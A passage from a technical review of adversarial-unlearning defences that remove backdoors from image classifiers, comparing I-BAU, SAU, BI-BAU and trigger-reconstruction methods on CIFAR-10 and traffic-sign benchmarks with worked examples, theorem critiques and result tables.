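*H* = θδ − δ²/2, with θ = 2

The loss is highest at δ = θ, where it equals θ²/2, so the true gradient of the worst-case loss is θ, which is 2 here. Suppose the search stops early, at δ = 1.

| Quantity | Formula | Value at θ = 2, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct term, ∇₂*H* | δ | 1 |
| Gradient in δ, ∇₁*H* | θ − δ | 1 |
| Response of δ to the weight, ∇δ | −(−1)⁻¹ × 1 | 1 |
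| Correction, (∇δ)ᵀ∇₁*H* | 1 × (θ − δ) | 1 |
| Hypergradient | δ + (θ − δ) | 2 |

Treating δ as a constant would give only half the true gradient, and the correction supplies the other half. If the search had reached δ = 2, the direct term would be 2 and the correction would be zero, so the correction matters because the inner search is imperfect. The correction is exact here because *H* is quadratic, unlike a network's loss.

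The correction can also make the gradient less accurate. Suppose the defender had limited δ to at most 1. Then the maximum is at δ = 1, the worst-case loss is θ − 1/2, and its gradient is 1. The direct term alone gives this gradient, but the correction doubles it. The formula assumes that the optimum lies strictly inside the norm bound, which is a reason to choose a large *C*.

### The algorithm and its solver

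Each round of I-BAU has four steps:

1. Set δ to zero.
2. Take several gradient steps that increase *H*, keeping the norm of δ within *C*.
3. Estimate the correction term with an iterative solver.
4. Move the weights a small step against the sum of the direct term and the correction.

The solver comes from Grazzi, Franceschi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Iteration Complexity of Hypergradient Computation*, which compares ways of differentiating through an inner problem. It never builds or inverts the large matrices. Starting from *v* = 0, it repeats

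*v* ← *v* + α·∇₁²*H*·*v* + ∇₁*H*

where α is the step size of the inner search, and then takes α(∇²₁₂*H*)ᵀ*v* as the correction. Each repetition needs only the product of the curvature matrix and a vector, which automatic differentiation can compute without storing the matrix. In the one-pixel example with α = 0.5, the estimated correction is 0.5 after one repetition, then 0.75, 0.875, 0.94 and 0.97. Zeng and colleagues used five repetitions, which here would give a gradient of 1.97 instead of 2.

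An alternative is to record every step of the inner search and backpropagate through all of them, but memory use then grows with the length of the search. In one of Grazzi and colleagues' text-classification tests, it exceeded 11 GB somewhere between 50 and 100 steps. The implicit method needs only the final δ. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that starting the solver from the vector it found at the previous update may speed up convergence.

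Recommended settings vary. Zeng and colleagues give a learning rate of 0.1 for both the inner and outer steps, but used 0.0001 against WaNet. The example command in the official code, reds-lab's *I-BAU*, uses 0.001 with three rounds and five solver iterations. In BackdoorBench, a widely used collection of attacks and defences, *defense.i_bau* defaults to ten rounds and ten iterations. Zeng and colleagues also found that the same experiments needed more rounds on other models of graphics card. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can tune these settings to protect clean accuracy, but can't measure the ASR.

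### What the theorems assume

Zeng and colleagues prove one theorem about the accuracy of the hypergradient and two about new images. The first adapts a result of Grazzi and colleagues. After *t* steps of the search and the solver, the error in the hypergradient is at most

(*c*₁ + *c*₂ (1 − *q*ᵗ)/(1 − *q*))·ρ(*t*) + *c*₃ *q*ᵗ

The constants depend on how smooth the loss is, ρ(*t*) measures how far the search is from its solution, and *q* is a number below 1 that sets how fast the solver converges. Both parts shrink as *t* grows. At the best step size, *q* = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Five solver iterations reduce the last term to 37% of its starting value if κ is 10, but only to 90% if κ is 100. Grazzi and colleagues show that the convergence of another solver, the conjugate gradient method, depends on the square root of κ, so uneven curvature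 slows it less.

The theorem assumes that *H* is strongly convex in δ, so it curves upwards in every direction. This appears to be a sign error, because a search for a maximum needs a loss that curves downwards, as in the one-pixel example. The proof differentiates the inner step as if it decreased *H*.

The assumption is unrealistic even with the sign corrected. Even a linear classifier violates it, because its cross-entropy loss is convex in δ and therefore highest at the edge of the permitted region. A deep network's loss generally curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, and each solver iteration enlarges the error in the upward directions. When Grazzi and colleagues trained networks whose internal state is the fixed point of a repeated calculation, without a constraint that guaranteed convergence, the implicit methods were unstable at all but a few learning rates. Stopping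 after five iterations probably protects I-BAU from the worst of this, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. The theorem also bounds only the error of a single gradient, which doesn't show that repeated updates will remove a backdoor.

The other two theorems ask whether a model that resists δ on the clean set will also resist it on new images. For linear classifiers, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the error on new images carrying δ is at most

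*R* + 2*C*_θ(χ + *C*)/√*n* + 3√(ln(1/ξ)/(2*n*))

*R* is the share of perturbed clean images that the model gets wrong or classifies by too small a margin, *C*_θ limits the size of the weights, and χ limits the size of the images. The assumptions are mild, but a deep network is not a linear classifier. At 95% confidence, the last term alone is about 5 percentage points with 5,000 clean images and about 37 with 100. The corresponding bound for adversarial examples has an extra factor of √*d* in its middle term, where *d* is the number of input values. That factor is about 55 for CIFAR-10, so resistance to one shared perturbation should carry over to new images much more easily than resistance to perturbations tailored to each image.

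The theorem for neural networks assumes bounded weights and activation functions whose output can't change too abruptly, and common networks can meet these conditions. The printed bound does not support Zeng and colleagues' conclusion from the theorem that more clean images improve generalisation. One of its constants, *a*₁, contains a factor of √*n*, which cancels the improvement from a larger clean set and leaves a bound that grows slowly with *n*.

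Their experiments support the conclusion. The gap between training and test error after repair shrank from 1.67 points with 500 clean images to 0.35 with 5,000. In a second experiment, three networks whose widest layers had 512, 832 and 1,024 units showed gaps of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.24 points. Zeng and colleagues present this as agreement with the theorem, but the bound grows with network width. The three networks also had different architectures, so width may not explain the differences.

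The theorems apply to new images, but only to changes within the norm bound. A model could satisfy them and still respond to a trigger that exceeds the bound.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs

For the main tests, Zeng and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data and used a small VGG network with six convolutional layers. They gave the defender 5,000 clean images from the test set and evaluated the results on the rest. Two of the triggers are nearly invisible, one limited to a few pixels (ℓ₀) and the other spread faintly over the image (ℓ₂). The Smooth trigger avoids the high-frequency artefacts that many patterns leave. ASR figures are percentages, and accuracy changes are in percentage points.

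| Attack | CIFAR-10 ASR before | CIFAR-10 ASR after | Accuracy change | Traffic signs ASR before | Traffic signs ASR after | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.28 | 12.30 | −1.59 | 99.18 | 3.32 | +1.69 |
| Blend | 99.78 | 12.96 | −2.52 | 99.91 | 5.01 | +1.45 |
| ℓ₀ invisible | 100 | 9.54 | −1.28 | 100 | 0.42 | +1.52 |
| ℓ₂ invisible | 100 | 7.48 | −1.78 | 99.91 | 0.45 | +0.18 |
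| Smooth | 99.24 | 18.30 | −1.88 | 99.89 | 0.22 | +1.09 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 99.66 | 9.82 | −1.58 | 99.98 | 5.11 | +0.92 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 99.96 | 3.42 | −1.34 | 100 | 2.55 | +1.60 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 85.02 | 10.46 | −6.04 | 95.42 | 0.04 | +2.03 |

I-BAU never failed badly, but each of the six competing defences failed badly on at least three of the CIFAR-10 attacks. Neural Cleanse did better than I-BAU against BadNets, reducing the attack's success rate to 8.76%, and fine-pruning did better against the Smooth trigger, reducing it to 9.44%. The rise in accuracy on traffic signs probably comes from the clean images, which the model had not seen before.

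The CIFAR-10 figures depend on when training stopped, because accuracy falls as I-BAU continues. Zeng and colleagues reported its ASR at the point where its accuracy matched that of the most effective competitor. This is a fair way to compare methods, but a defender repairing a real model would have no such stopping point. For traffic signs, they ran I-BAU for a fixed 100 rounds.

For one BadNets model, they plotted the network's features in two dimensions. After one round, triggered images were back in the clusters of their true classes, which suggests that the model was recognising them again and not just avoiding the target class.

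In a harder test, one model contained seven triggers, each with its own target class. On CIFAR-10, I-BAU reduced their average ASR from 98.37% to 12.96%, with BadNets the highest at 18.64%. This took more than 200 rounds, and clean accuracy fell from 85.96% to 77.44%. Neural attention distillation, which fine-tunes a copy of the model and uses it as a teacher, did about equally well, with an average ASR of 10.93% and accuracy of 77.38%. On traffic signs, I-BAU reduced the average ASR to 4.18% and accuracy rose to 99.09%, while accuracy after distillation was only 10.83%. Much of that failure may be due to the preprocessing, which randomly flipped images and so changed the meaning of some signs.

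Lower poisoning rates made little difference. The ASR after I-BAU was 9.78% when 5% of the training images carried the Trojan Attack watermark, and 13.08% when 0.5% did. I-BAU also remained effective on this trigger with as few as 100 clean images.

I-BAU was just as insensitive to the norm bound on traffic signs. The watermark has a norm of 8.74, and bounds larger than this removed the backdoor with little effect on accuracy. So did a search limited only by the valid range of pixel values. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend a large bound, but they tested this only on the dataset where accuracy was hardest to damage.

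In the single-target attacks, one round of I-BAU was usually enough. I-BAU took an average of 6.82 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 7.84 seconds on traffic signs to bring ASR below 20%. On CIFAR-10, fine-pruning took 45 seconds, distillation 80, Neural Cleanse 385 and TABOR 1,123. These times make I-BAU about 7 times faster than fine-pruning and 12 times faster than distillation, whereas the abstract claims it is more than 13 times faster than the most efficient competitor. Timing also stopped once ASR fell below 20%, which a real defender couldn't observe, so a defender would run extra rounds to be safe.

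In 20 runs against BadNets, I-BAU reduced ASR faster and more smoothly than plain alternation, with slightly higher accuracy. I-BAU changes both the search for δ and the weight update, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the hypergradient.

### Triggers that one added pattern cannot reproduce

I-BAU assumes that a trigger adds the same δ to every image. Even simple attacks fit this assumption only loosely. A white square replaces pixels, so the change depends on their original values, although adding a large value and clipping at white gives the same result. Blend adds a fixed picture but also fades the original image. WaNet and Input-Aware fit much less well, because no single δ can reproduce WaNet's warp or Input-Aware's triggers, which differ for each image.

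Zeng and colleagues nevertheless report success against both. On a WaNet model released by that attack's developers, I-BAU reduced ASR from 99.62% to 10.80%, and accuracy fell from 94.36% to 92.86%. On Input-Aware, it reduced ASR from 99.20% to 9.58%, and accuracy fell by 0.82 points.

They also tested two less common attacks. One replaced whole training images with a picture of Hello Kitty, and three rounds of I-BAU stopped the model from assigning that picture to the target class. The other, Hidden Trigger, hides its poison in calculated noise. It succeeded only 18.3% of the time with the original noise limit of 16, so they raised the limit to 50, which increased the success rate to 89%. I-BAU reduced this to 11.10% after 20 rounds and 0.23% after 90.

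Zeng and colleagues offer no theoretical explanation for these results and leave the question to future work. The search may not have found anything like the true triggers. Wu and Wang reduced Input-Aware's success rate to about 1% by fine-tuning on clean images alone, and I-BAU's updates also train the model on correct labels. The appendix tests don't compare I-BAU with plain fine-tuning, so they can't separate the effect of δ from that of further training.

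A later test casts further doubt on the role of δ. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran I-BAU on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a clean set equal to 5% of the training data. Refool, one of the attacks they added, uses a reflection, like one in a window, as its trigger.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after I-BAU | Accuracy change, in points |
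|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.70 | 1.50 | −0.14 |
| WaNet | 99.90 | 2.80 | −4.82 |
| Input-Aware | 99.90 | 4.30 | −3.78 |
| SSBA | 99.10 | 9.60 | −3.94 |
| Refool | 99.30 | 12.30 | −6.19 |
| Blend | 100 | 46.40 | −1.02 |
| SIG | 99.44 | 93.62 | −3.00 |
| Narcissus | 99.78 | 99.68 | −2.50 |

This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect under the additive assumption. I-BAU removed most of the effect of WaNet, Input-Aware and SSBA, whose pixel changes depend on the image. It failed on SIG and Narcissus, which add one fixed pattern and so fit the assumption best. The inner search could in principle find those patterns, but it can miss a trigger even when the set of permitted changes contains it. The result for Blend is also much worse than the 12.96% that Zeng and colleagues reported, perhaps because the network was different and the clean set was smaller.

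Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures on SIG and Narcissus to these attacks' clean-label poisoning, which leads the network to learn the trigger together with the target class's ordinary features, making it hard to weaken one without disturbing the other. I-BAU may not have fully erased the WaNet backdoor despite the low ASR, since Zhu and colleagues' measure of leftover backdoor activity inside the network was still 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1.

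## Adversarial unlearning with input-specific perturbations

I-BAU searches for one perturbation that fools the model on the whole clean set, but no single added pattern can reproduce the triggers of Input-Aware, SSBA or WaNet. A defender can instead search for a separate perturbation for each clean image, as ordinary adversarial training does. This search covers any trigger that makes a small enough change, but it also covers many adversarial examples unrelated to the backdoor, and a model trained to resist all of them loses accuracy. Later methods therefore try to pick out the perturbations that use the backdoor.

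### Why adversarial risk bounds backdoor risk

*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of this kind, SAU. It starts from two quantities, both measured on clean images from outside the target class. The backdoor risk, which is the ASR, is the share of these images that the model assigns to the target class once the trigger is added. The adversarial risk is the share that the model assigns to any wrong class under at least one permitted perturbation. The defender chooses which perturbations to permit, for example all those that change no pixel by more than a set amount.

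Suppose that the trigger's change to each image is a permitted one. Whenever the trigger works on an image, at least one permitted perturbation then fools the model, namely the trigger itself. It follows that

backdoor risk ≤ adversarial risk

A defender who reduced the adversarial risk to zero would therefore remove the backdoor without knowing the trigger or the target class. However, the bound is very loose. A classifier trained without a backdoor has a backdoor risk near zero, but perturbations as large as most triggers can fool it on almost every image. Wei and colleagues tried plain adversarial training on a model with a Blend backdoor, using Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. ASR fluctuated during training, and clean accuracy fell considerably.

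### Three types of adversarial example

SAU keeps a frozen copy of the backdoored model and compares its predictions with those of the model under repair. Suppose the target class is "airplane" and the defender finds three perturbations of one frog photograph, each of which fools the model under repair:

| Type | Backdoored model predicts | Model under repair predicts | Could the perturbation be a trigger that still works? |
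|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mistake | Airplane | Airplane | Yes |
| New mistake | Frog | Truck | No, it never fooled the backdoored model |
| Different mistakes | Airplane | Truck | No, it no longer produces the attacker's class |

If the trigger worked on this frog before the repair and still works now, both models must classify the triggered image as "airplane". Every triggered image on which the backdoor still works is therefore a shared adversarial example, meaning that both models assign it the same wrong class. A shared adversarial example need not come from the backdoor, since a natural weakness may also lead both models to classify the frog as a cat.

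For images on which the trigger originally worked, Wei and colleagues count only shared adversarial examples. For the few on which it never worked, they count all adversarial examples, because a careless repair could make the trigger start working on those images. The resulting risk lies between the backdoor risk and the full adversarial risk, so it bounds the backdoor risk more tightly than the full adversarial risk does.

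The defender doesn't know which images the trigger worked on or which belong to the target class, so SAU simply counts shared adversarial examples over the whole clean set. The cost of these two shortcuts is usually small. For a clean set with ten classes of equal size, Wei and colleagues' analysis implies

ASR after repair ≤ (10/9)·*R* + (1 − ASR before repair)

where *R* is the share of clean images with a shared adversarial example. If the trigger originally worked 98% of the time and no shared examples remained, ASR on these images could be at most 2%. But *R* refers to the worst permitted perturbation for each image, which a short search may miss.

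### How SAU finds and unlearns shared examples

SAU solves a two-level problem. Let *f*₀ be the frozen backdoored model and *f* the model under repair. For each clean image *x* with label *y*, the inner level looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

0.01 × ½[ℓ(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) + ℓ(*f*₀(*x* + δ), *y*)] − JS(*f*(*x* + δ), *f*₀(*x* + δ))

The first part rewards perturbations that fool both models. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ, so subtracting it favours perturbations on which the models agree. The outer level changes the weights of *f* to minimise

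ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) − log(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that *f* assigns to the class that *f*₀ predicts for *x* + δ. The second term applies only when *f*₀'s prediction is wrong.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Copy the backdoored model and freeze one copy.
2. For each batch of clean images, run projected gradient descent (PGD) for five steps. Each step moves the pixels in the direction that raises the inner objective, then limits the total change to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.
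3. Update the unfrozen copy using the outer loss.
4. Repeat for 100 passes through the clean set on CIFAR-10, or 20 on Tiny ImageNet.

The two copies start out identical, so at first every adversarial example is shared. Other types appear only as the model under repair changes.

The outer loss differs from both correct-label training and gradient ascent. In the earlier example, the model gives a triggered image of a frog probabilities of 0.98 for "airplane", 0.01 for "frog" and 0.01 for "truck". SAU's second term pushes these scores by −0.98, +0.49 and +0.49. The push away from "airplane" is as strong as with correct labels and fades as the probability of "airplane" falls, so training has a natural end point. But the term raises the score for "frog" no more than the score for "truck", so the model can satisfy it with any answer except the attacker's.

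### What SAU achieved

Wei and colleagues tested SAU on CIFAR-10 with a variant of ResNet-18, a poisoning rate of 10% and 2,500 clean images. Figures are percentages, except accuracy changes, which are in percentage points.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after SAU | Triggered images classified correctly after SAU | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.03 | 1.53 | 88.81 | −2.01 |
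| Blend | 99.92 | 6.14 | 64.89 | −2.51 |
| Input-Aware | 98.26 | 1.27 | 88.54 | +0.92 |
| Smooth | 99.28 | 4.18 | 81.54 | −2.87 |
| SIG | 98.27 | 1.67 | 57.96 | +4.08 |
| SSBA | 97.86 | 1.79 | 85.83 | −2.04 |
| WaNet | 89.73 | 1.02 | 90.28 | +0.01 |

SAU reduced average ASR to 2.51%, compared with 29.96% for Neural Cleanse, and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.6 points. I-BAU did slightly better than SAU on BadNets and SIG but left ASR at 63.36% on Input-Aware, although Zeng and colleagues had reported 9.58%. SAU also worked on all-to-all attacks, with an ASR between 1.02% and 2.17% for BadNets, Blend, Input-Aware and SIG.

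The fourth column shows the weakness of a loss that only requires disagreement. After SAU, the SIG trigger almost never produced the target class, yet the model misclassified about 42% of the triggered images. The problem was much worse on traffic signs with another network, VGG19. SAU cut Input-Aware's ASR to 0.01%, but the model classified only 11.34% of the triggered signs correctly, compared with 72.08% after I-BAU.

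On Tiny ImageNet, SAU brought ASR below 1% for BadNets, Blend, Input-Aware and Smooth, but lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 5.7 points. It failed on WaNet. Wei and colleagues note that the warp's largest change to any pixel averages 0.348 on this dataset, which is more than the search allows, compared with 0.172 on CIFAR-10. This can't be the whole explanation, because SAU removed BadNets on both datasets even though its white square changes a dark pixel by almost 1. It may have worked there because smaller changes also activate the BadNets backdoor.

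Wei and colleagues tested which part of SAU matters by replacing each level of the problem with its counterpart from ordinary adversarial training, again on Tiny ImageNet. Each cell gives ASR, then clean accuracy.

| Search | Weight update | BadNets | Blend | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | SAU | 0.27 / 50.60 | 0.02 / 51.47 | 0.72 / 51.31 |
| Shared | Ordinary | 0.30 / 37.21 | 1.77 / 38.35 | 0.17 / 36.68 |
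| Ordinary | SAU | 28.57 / 53.05 | 69.22 / 53.16 | 68.65 / 52.57 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 2.48 / 46.66 | 38.03 / 46.39 | 13.68 / 46.69 |

Searching for shared examples removes the backdoor, and the weaker requirement in the weight update protects accuracy. Requiring the correct label for every shared example lowered accuracy by another 13 to 15 points.

SAU is less reliable than its CIFAR-10 average suggests. On VGG19 with a poisoning rate of 5%, the SIG attack still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 73.47% after SAU. Zhu and colleagues also used 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images as the clean set. They measured an average ASR of 9.96% after SAU, with SIG at 35.22%. Accuracy fell by an average of 6.1 points in their tests, ten times the loss that Wei and colleagues reported.

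### Whether adversarial examples lead to the backdoor

SAU's bound covers the worst permitted perturbation, but the method works in practice only if a short search finds perturbations that use the backdoor. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, found evidence that it does. They attacked CIFAR-10 models with untargeted perturbations, which aim for any wrong class. In a clean model the errors were spread evenly, which would put about 11% in each of the nine wrong classes. In models with a WaNet backdoor, at least 40% of the errors were in the target class, whichever class that was. These adversarial examples also had features closer to those of triggered images than a clean model's adversarial examples did.

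Mu and colleagues suggest that the attack can easily exploit the backdoor neurons. They also prove, for a linear classifier whose trigger adds a fixed patch, that a substantial part of the adversarial perturbation points in the patch's direction. The proof doesn't cover deep networks or triggers that warp the image. They use the observation to repair the model by fine-tuning it on its own adversarial examples with correct labels, then on clean images to recover accuracy. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* describes a related effect, in which an attack on a triggered image often restores the original class.

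However, an adversarial example doesn't have to use the backdoor. An untargeted attack only needs to lower the score of the correct class, and the easiest way to get a cat misclassified may be to make it look like a dog. Even in the tests by Mu and colleagues, up to 60% of the adversarial examples landed outside the target class. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that even an attack aimed at the target class can exploit any weakness in the model. In their experiments, PGD aimed at that class could reach the same region of the network's features as the trigger. Adversarial examples can therefore lead to the backdoor, but a defender who doesn't know the target class can't rely on an untargeted search to find it.

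### Unlearning as a third task

Zhu and colleagues wanted a rule for choosing adversarial examples. Their method, blind inversion-backdoor adversarial unlearning (BI-BAU), treats the model's history as three successive tasks: learning to classify clean images, learning the backdoor, and unlearning the backdoor. Models that learn one task after another are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task destroys an earlier skill. Researchers usually try to prevent this, but here the defender wants the model to forget the backdoor while keeping its ability to classify clean images.

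Real training mixes clean and poisoned images, so the order is a simplification. Zhu and colleagues tested this simplification with BadNets on CIFAR-10. They trained one model on everything at once, one mainly on the backdoor and then on clean images, and one in the reverse order. All three ended with similar accuracy and ASR. The test covers only one simple attack, and each stage included a few examples from the other task.

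Let θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ be the weights after each task. Zhu and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel approximation, which treats a very wide network's output as a linear function of its weights. Between the clean model and the purified one, the output for an input *x* then changes by

*g*(*x*) · [(θ₂ − θ₁) + (θ₃ − θ₂)]

where *g*(*x*) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. They define complete unlearning as a change of zero on both clean and triggered inputs, so that the purified model behaves like one that never learned the backdoor.

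Unlearning has to cancel the backdoor task's effect on triggered inputs, which it does if its weight change, θ₃ − θ₂, equals −(θ₂ − θ₁), the reverse of the change from backdoor training. If the clean and backdoor tasks are orthogonal, backdoor training had no effect on clean inputs, so unlearning must have none either. Zhu and colleagues conclude that unlearning should move the weights opposite to the backdoor task and orthogonal to the clean task. For example, if clean training moved the weights east and backdoor training moved them north, unlearning should move them south. If backdoor training moved them north-east, no direction meets both conditions, and the defender has to lose some accuracy or leave some of the backdoor.

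The proof shows only that this condition is sufficient, although they call it necessary. A leftover change in the weights does no harm if it is orthogonal to *g*(*x*) for every relevant input.

The defender can't observe θ₂ − θ₁, so Zhu and colleagues restate the condition in terms of images. Ideally, the backdoored model assigns the adversarial example to the target class and a clean model labels it correctly. A frog image with the real trigger meets this condition, since the backdoored model classifies it as "airplane" and a clean model classifies it as "frog".

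### Blind inversion and its solution

The defender has no clean model to check the second requirement against. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a blind inversion problem, which means recovering a hidden input from an output without fully knowing the process that connects them. A familiar example is sharpening a photograph without knowing what blurred it. Here the hidden input is the adversarial example *x̃*, the output is the correct label *y*, and the unknown process is the clean model with weights θ.

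The objective is to find the most probable weights given the labels. For any distribution *q* over possible adversarial examples,

log *p*(θ | *y*) = *L*(*q*, θ) + KL(*q* ‖ *p*(*x̃* | θ, *y*))

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far *q* is from the distribution that the weights imply. It is never negative, so *L* is a lower bound on the objective. The expectation-maximisation algorithm alternates between an expectation step, which fixes θ and brings *q* closer to the implied distribution, and a maximisation step, which fixes *q* and adjusts θ to raise *L*. If both steps are exact, the objective never falls.

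BI-BAU's expectation step is a PGD search. For each image outside the target class *y*ₜ, it looks for the *x̃* that maximises

−ℓ(*f*₀(*x̃*), *y*ₜ) − ℓ_kd + ℓ_prior

The first term makes the backdoored model *f*₀ predict the target class. The second term is a knowledge-distillation loss. It is small when the model under repair still labels *x̃* correctly and gives probabilities close to those *f*₀ gave the original image. The model under repair is used here in place of the clean model, which is unavailable.

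The third term steers the change in the network's features, *z*(*x̃*) − *z*(*x*):

ℓ_prior = ⟨*z*(*x̃*) − *z*(*x*), *w*₀ − *w*⟩ − cos(β + *k*·π/2)

Here *w*₀ and *w* are the final-layer weights of the backdoored model and the model being repaired, and their difference approximates the backdoor direction. β is the angle between the feature change and the original features *z*(*x*). The cosine part is highest when β = 180° − 90°·*k*. With *k* = 1, the search favours a change at right angles to the clean features, which leaves them intact. With *k* = 0, it favours a change directly against them, which loses the image's content to reach the backdoor.

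In the maximisation step, the defender trains the model on clean images and on the new *x̃*, both with correct labels, and adds two penalties. The first, elastic weight consolidation, is (θ₂ − θ)ᵀ*F*₁(θ₂ − θ), where the Fisher information matrix *F*₁ measures how much each weight matters to predictions on clean images. It discourages changes to the weights that matter most. The second is 1/[1 + (θ₂ − θ)ᵀ*F*₃(θ₂ − θ)], where *F*₃ is the same measure for the adversarial examples. It encourages changes to the weights that matter most to those examples, because it shrinks as they change.

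The implementation only approximates expectation-maximisation. PGD returns one example per image instead of a distribution, so the guarantee that the objective never falls no longer holds. The search also starts with conflicting requirements, because before the first update the model under repair is identical to the backdoored model and can't label the same image both "airplane" and "frog".

If the target class is unknown, the defender replaces −ℓ(*f*₀(*x̃*), *y*ₜ) with ℓ(*f*₀(*x̃*), *y*) and uses clean images from every class. Any misclassification by the backdoored model then satisfies this term, so only the other two terms direct the search towards the backdoor.

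### How well BI-BAU worked

The table shows Zhu and colleagues' results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. ASR figures are percentages, and the last column gives the change in clean accuracy, in percentage points, for the version with an unknown target.

| Attack | ASR after SAU | ASR after BI-BAU, known target | ASR after BI-BAU, unknown target | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.40 | 1.90 | 1.10 | −1.94 |
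| Blend | 8.00 | 3.80 | 0.20 | −2.71 |
| WaNet | 1.82 | 2.20 | 1.20 | −0.65 |
| Refool | 3.10 | 3.80 | 4.10 | −4.01 |
| Input-Aware | 6.80 | 3.10 | 0.60 | −3.23 |
| SSBA | 12.10 | 2.30 | 1.40 | −2.85 |
| SIG | 35.22 | 6.26 | 0.51 | −10.52 |
| Narcissus | 10.30 | 15.08 | 2.24 | −8.88 |
| Average | 9.96 | 4.80 | 1.41 | −4.31 |

BI-BAU removed the SIG and Narcissus backdoors, which I-BAU had failed to remove, but removing these two also reduced accuracy the most, as the theory predicts for backdoors entangled with ordinary features. Surprisingly, the unknown-target version did better on average than the version given the target. Results also varied between runs. In a separate experiment, the unknown-target version left Narcissus with an attack success rate of 9.86%.

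These figures make BI-BAU look better than it would in practice, because Zhu and colleagues chose its settings to suit the attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do. They set *k* to 0.8 for most attacks, 0.4 for Refool, and 0.2 for SIG and Narcissus. For these three harder attacks, they also raised the learning rate fivefold and cut the weight of the penalty that protects clean accuracy by a factor of 100.

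BI-BAU outperformed BTI-DBF, which reconstructs triggers, on CIFAR-10, where BTI-DBF left an average ASR of 16.83%. On Tiny ImageNet, however, BTI-DBF had the lower ASR, averaging 1.40% with an accuracy of 41.15%. Zhu and colleagues report an average ASR of 1.90% there for the unknown-target version of BI-BAU, but their results for the eight attacks average 4.4%, with an accuracy of 41.1%. On traffic signs, this version had a lower average ASR than BTI-DBF (3.53% versus 6.91%), but its accuracy was 3.3 points lower. The known-target version failed against Blend on traffic signs, leaving an ASR of 67.77%.

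Zhu and colleagues also removed parts of BI-BAU and tested the rest on BadNets, Refool, Input-Aware and SSBA. Plain adversarial training reduced average ASR to 5.32%, with an accuracy of 85.12%. Adding only the two terms that protect clean features raised accuracy to 87.08% but also raised ASR to 10.15%. Adding only the two that target the backdoor lowered ASR to 3.00% and accuracy to 80.82%. With all four, ASR was 1.60% and accuracy 84.16%. The full method lowers ASR only modestly compared with plain adversarial training, but retuning revives the backdoor much less often after the full method.

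To test BI-BAU's main assumption, Zhu and colleagues built two attacks that move the backdoor's features closer to those of the target class during poisoned training. BI-BAU still reduced the attack success rate to 2.30% and 9.60%, but clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 75%.

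## When the reconstructed trigger differs from the true one

Neural Cleanse, I-BAU and SAU train a model against a substitute for the attacker's trigger. The substitute is rarely an exact copy, and whether the repair works depends on how it differs from the true trigger.

| Mismatch | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The search misses the target class | So many classes are targets that none looks unusual | The backdoor stays as it was |
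| The class is right but the pattern differs | A small patch stands in for a full-image blend | The true trigger weakens, perhaps only partly |
| The search cannot express the true trigger | One fixed pattern stands in for a warp | Hard to predict |
| The search finds natural features of the class | A face stands in for a sticker | The model learns to ignore the wrong thing |

### Missing the target class

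Zeng and colleagues compared I-BAU with three reconstruction methods on CIFAR-10. The table gives the ASR after repair with each method, as a percentage.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | DeepInspect | TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 8.76 | 48.50 | 8.12 |
| Blend | 33.96 | 52.62 | 21.26 |
| Smooth | 46.88 | 61.82 | 45.94 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 6.02 | 7.24 | 49.26 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 82.88 | 56.38 | No trigger found |
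| Seven triggers with seven targets, average | No trigger found | 30.37 | 40.68 |

Zeng and colleagues attribute the last two rows to an assumption shared by all three methods, that only a small minority of classes are targets. Neural Cleanse's outlier test can fail when most classes are targets. Suppose seven target classes have masks of sizes 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16, and the other three classes have masks of 66, 70 and 75. The median is then 14.5 and the scaled MAD is about 4.4, so the smallest mask has an anomaly index of only 1.0, half the threshold. The three untargeted classes have indices above 11, but Neural Cleanse ignores them because their masks are larger than the median.

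A defender can avoid this by skipping the test and unlearning a trigger for every class, as Wang and colleagues did on traffic signs. That works when each target class has its own trigger. In an all-to-all attack, a single trigger sends only about a tenth of CIFAR-10 images to any one class, so it isn't the kind of pattern Neural Cleanse searches for. The repair barely changed that attack's success rate, which had been 85.02%.

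A trigger search can also miss an ordinary single-target backdoor. When Zeng and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate from 20% to 5%, TABOR found no trigger in the watermark model, although the backdoor still worked on 99.88% of triggered images.

### Finding the class but not the pattern

Blend fails differently. Neural Cleanse identified Blend's target class in every one of Xu and colleagues' trials, so the 33.96% in the table probably reflects a poor reconstruction of the trigger. In principle, Neural Cleanse could reproduce the trigger exactly by setting every mask value to Blend's α and using the blended-in picture as the pattern, but its size penalty discourages this solution. With α at 0.2, for example, a mask over all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image adds up to 205, and the penalty favors any mask with a smaller total that also sends images to the target class.

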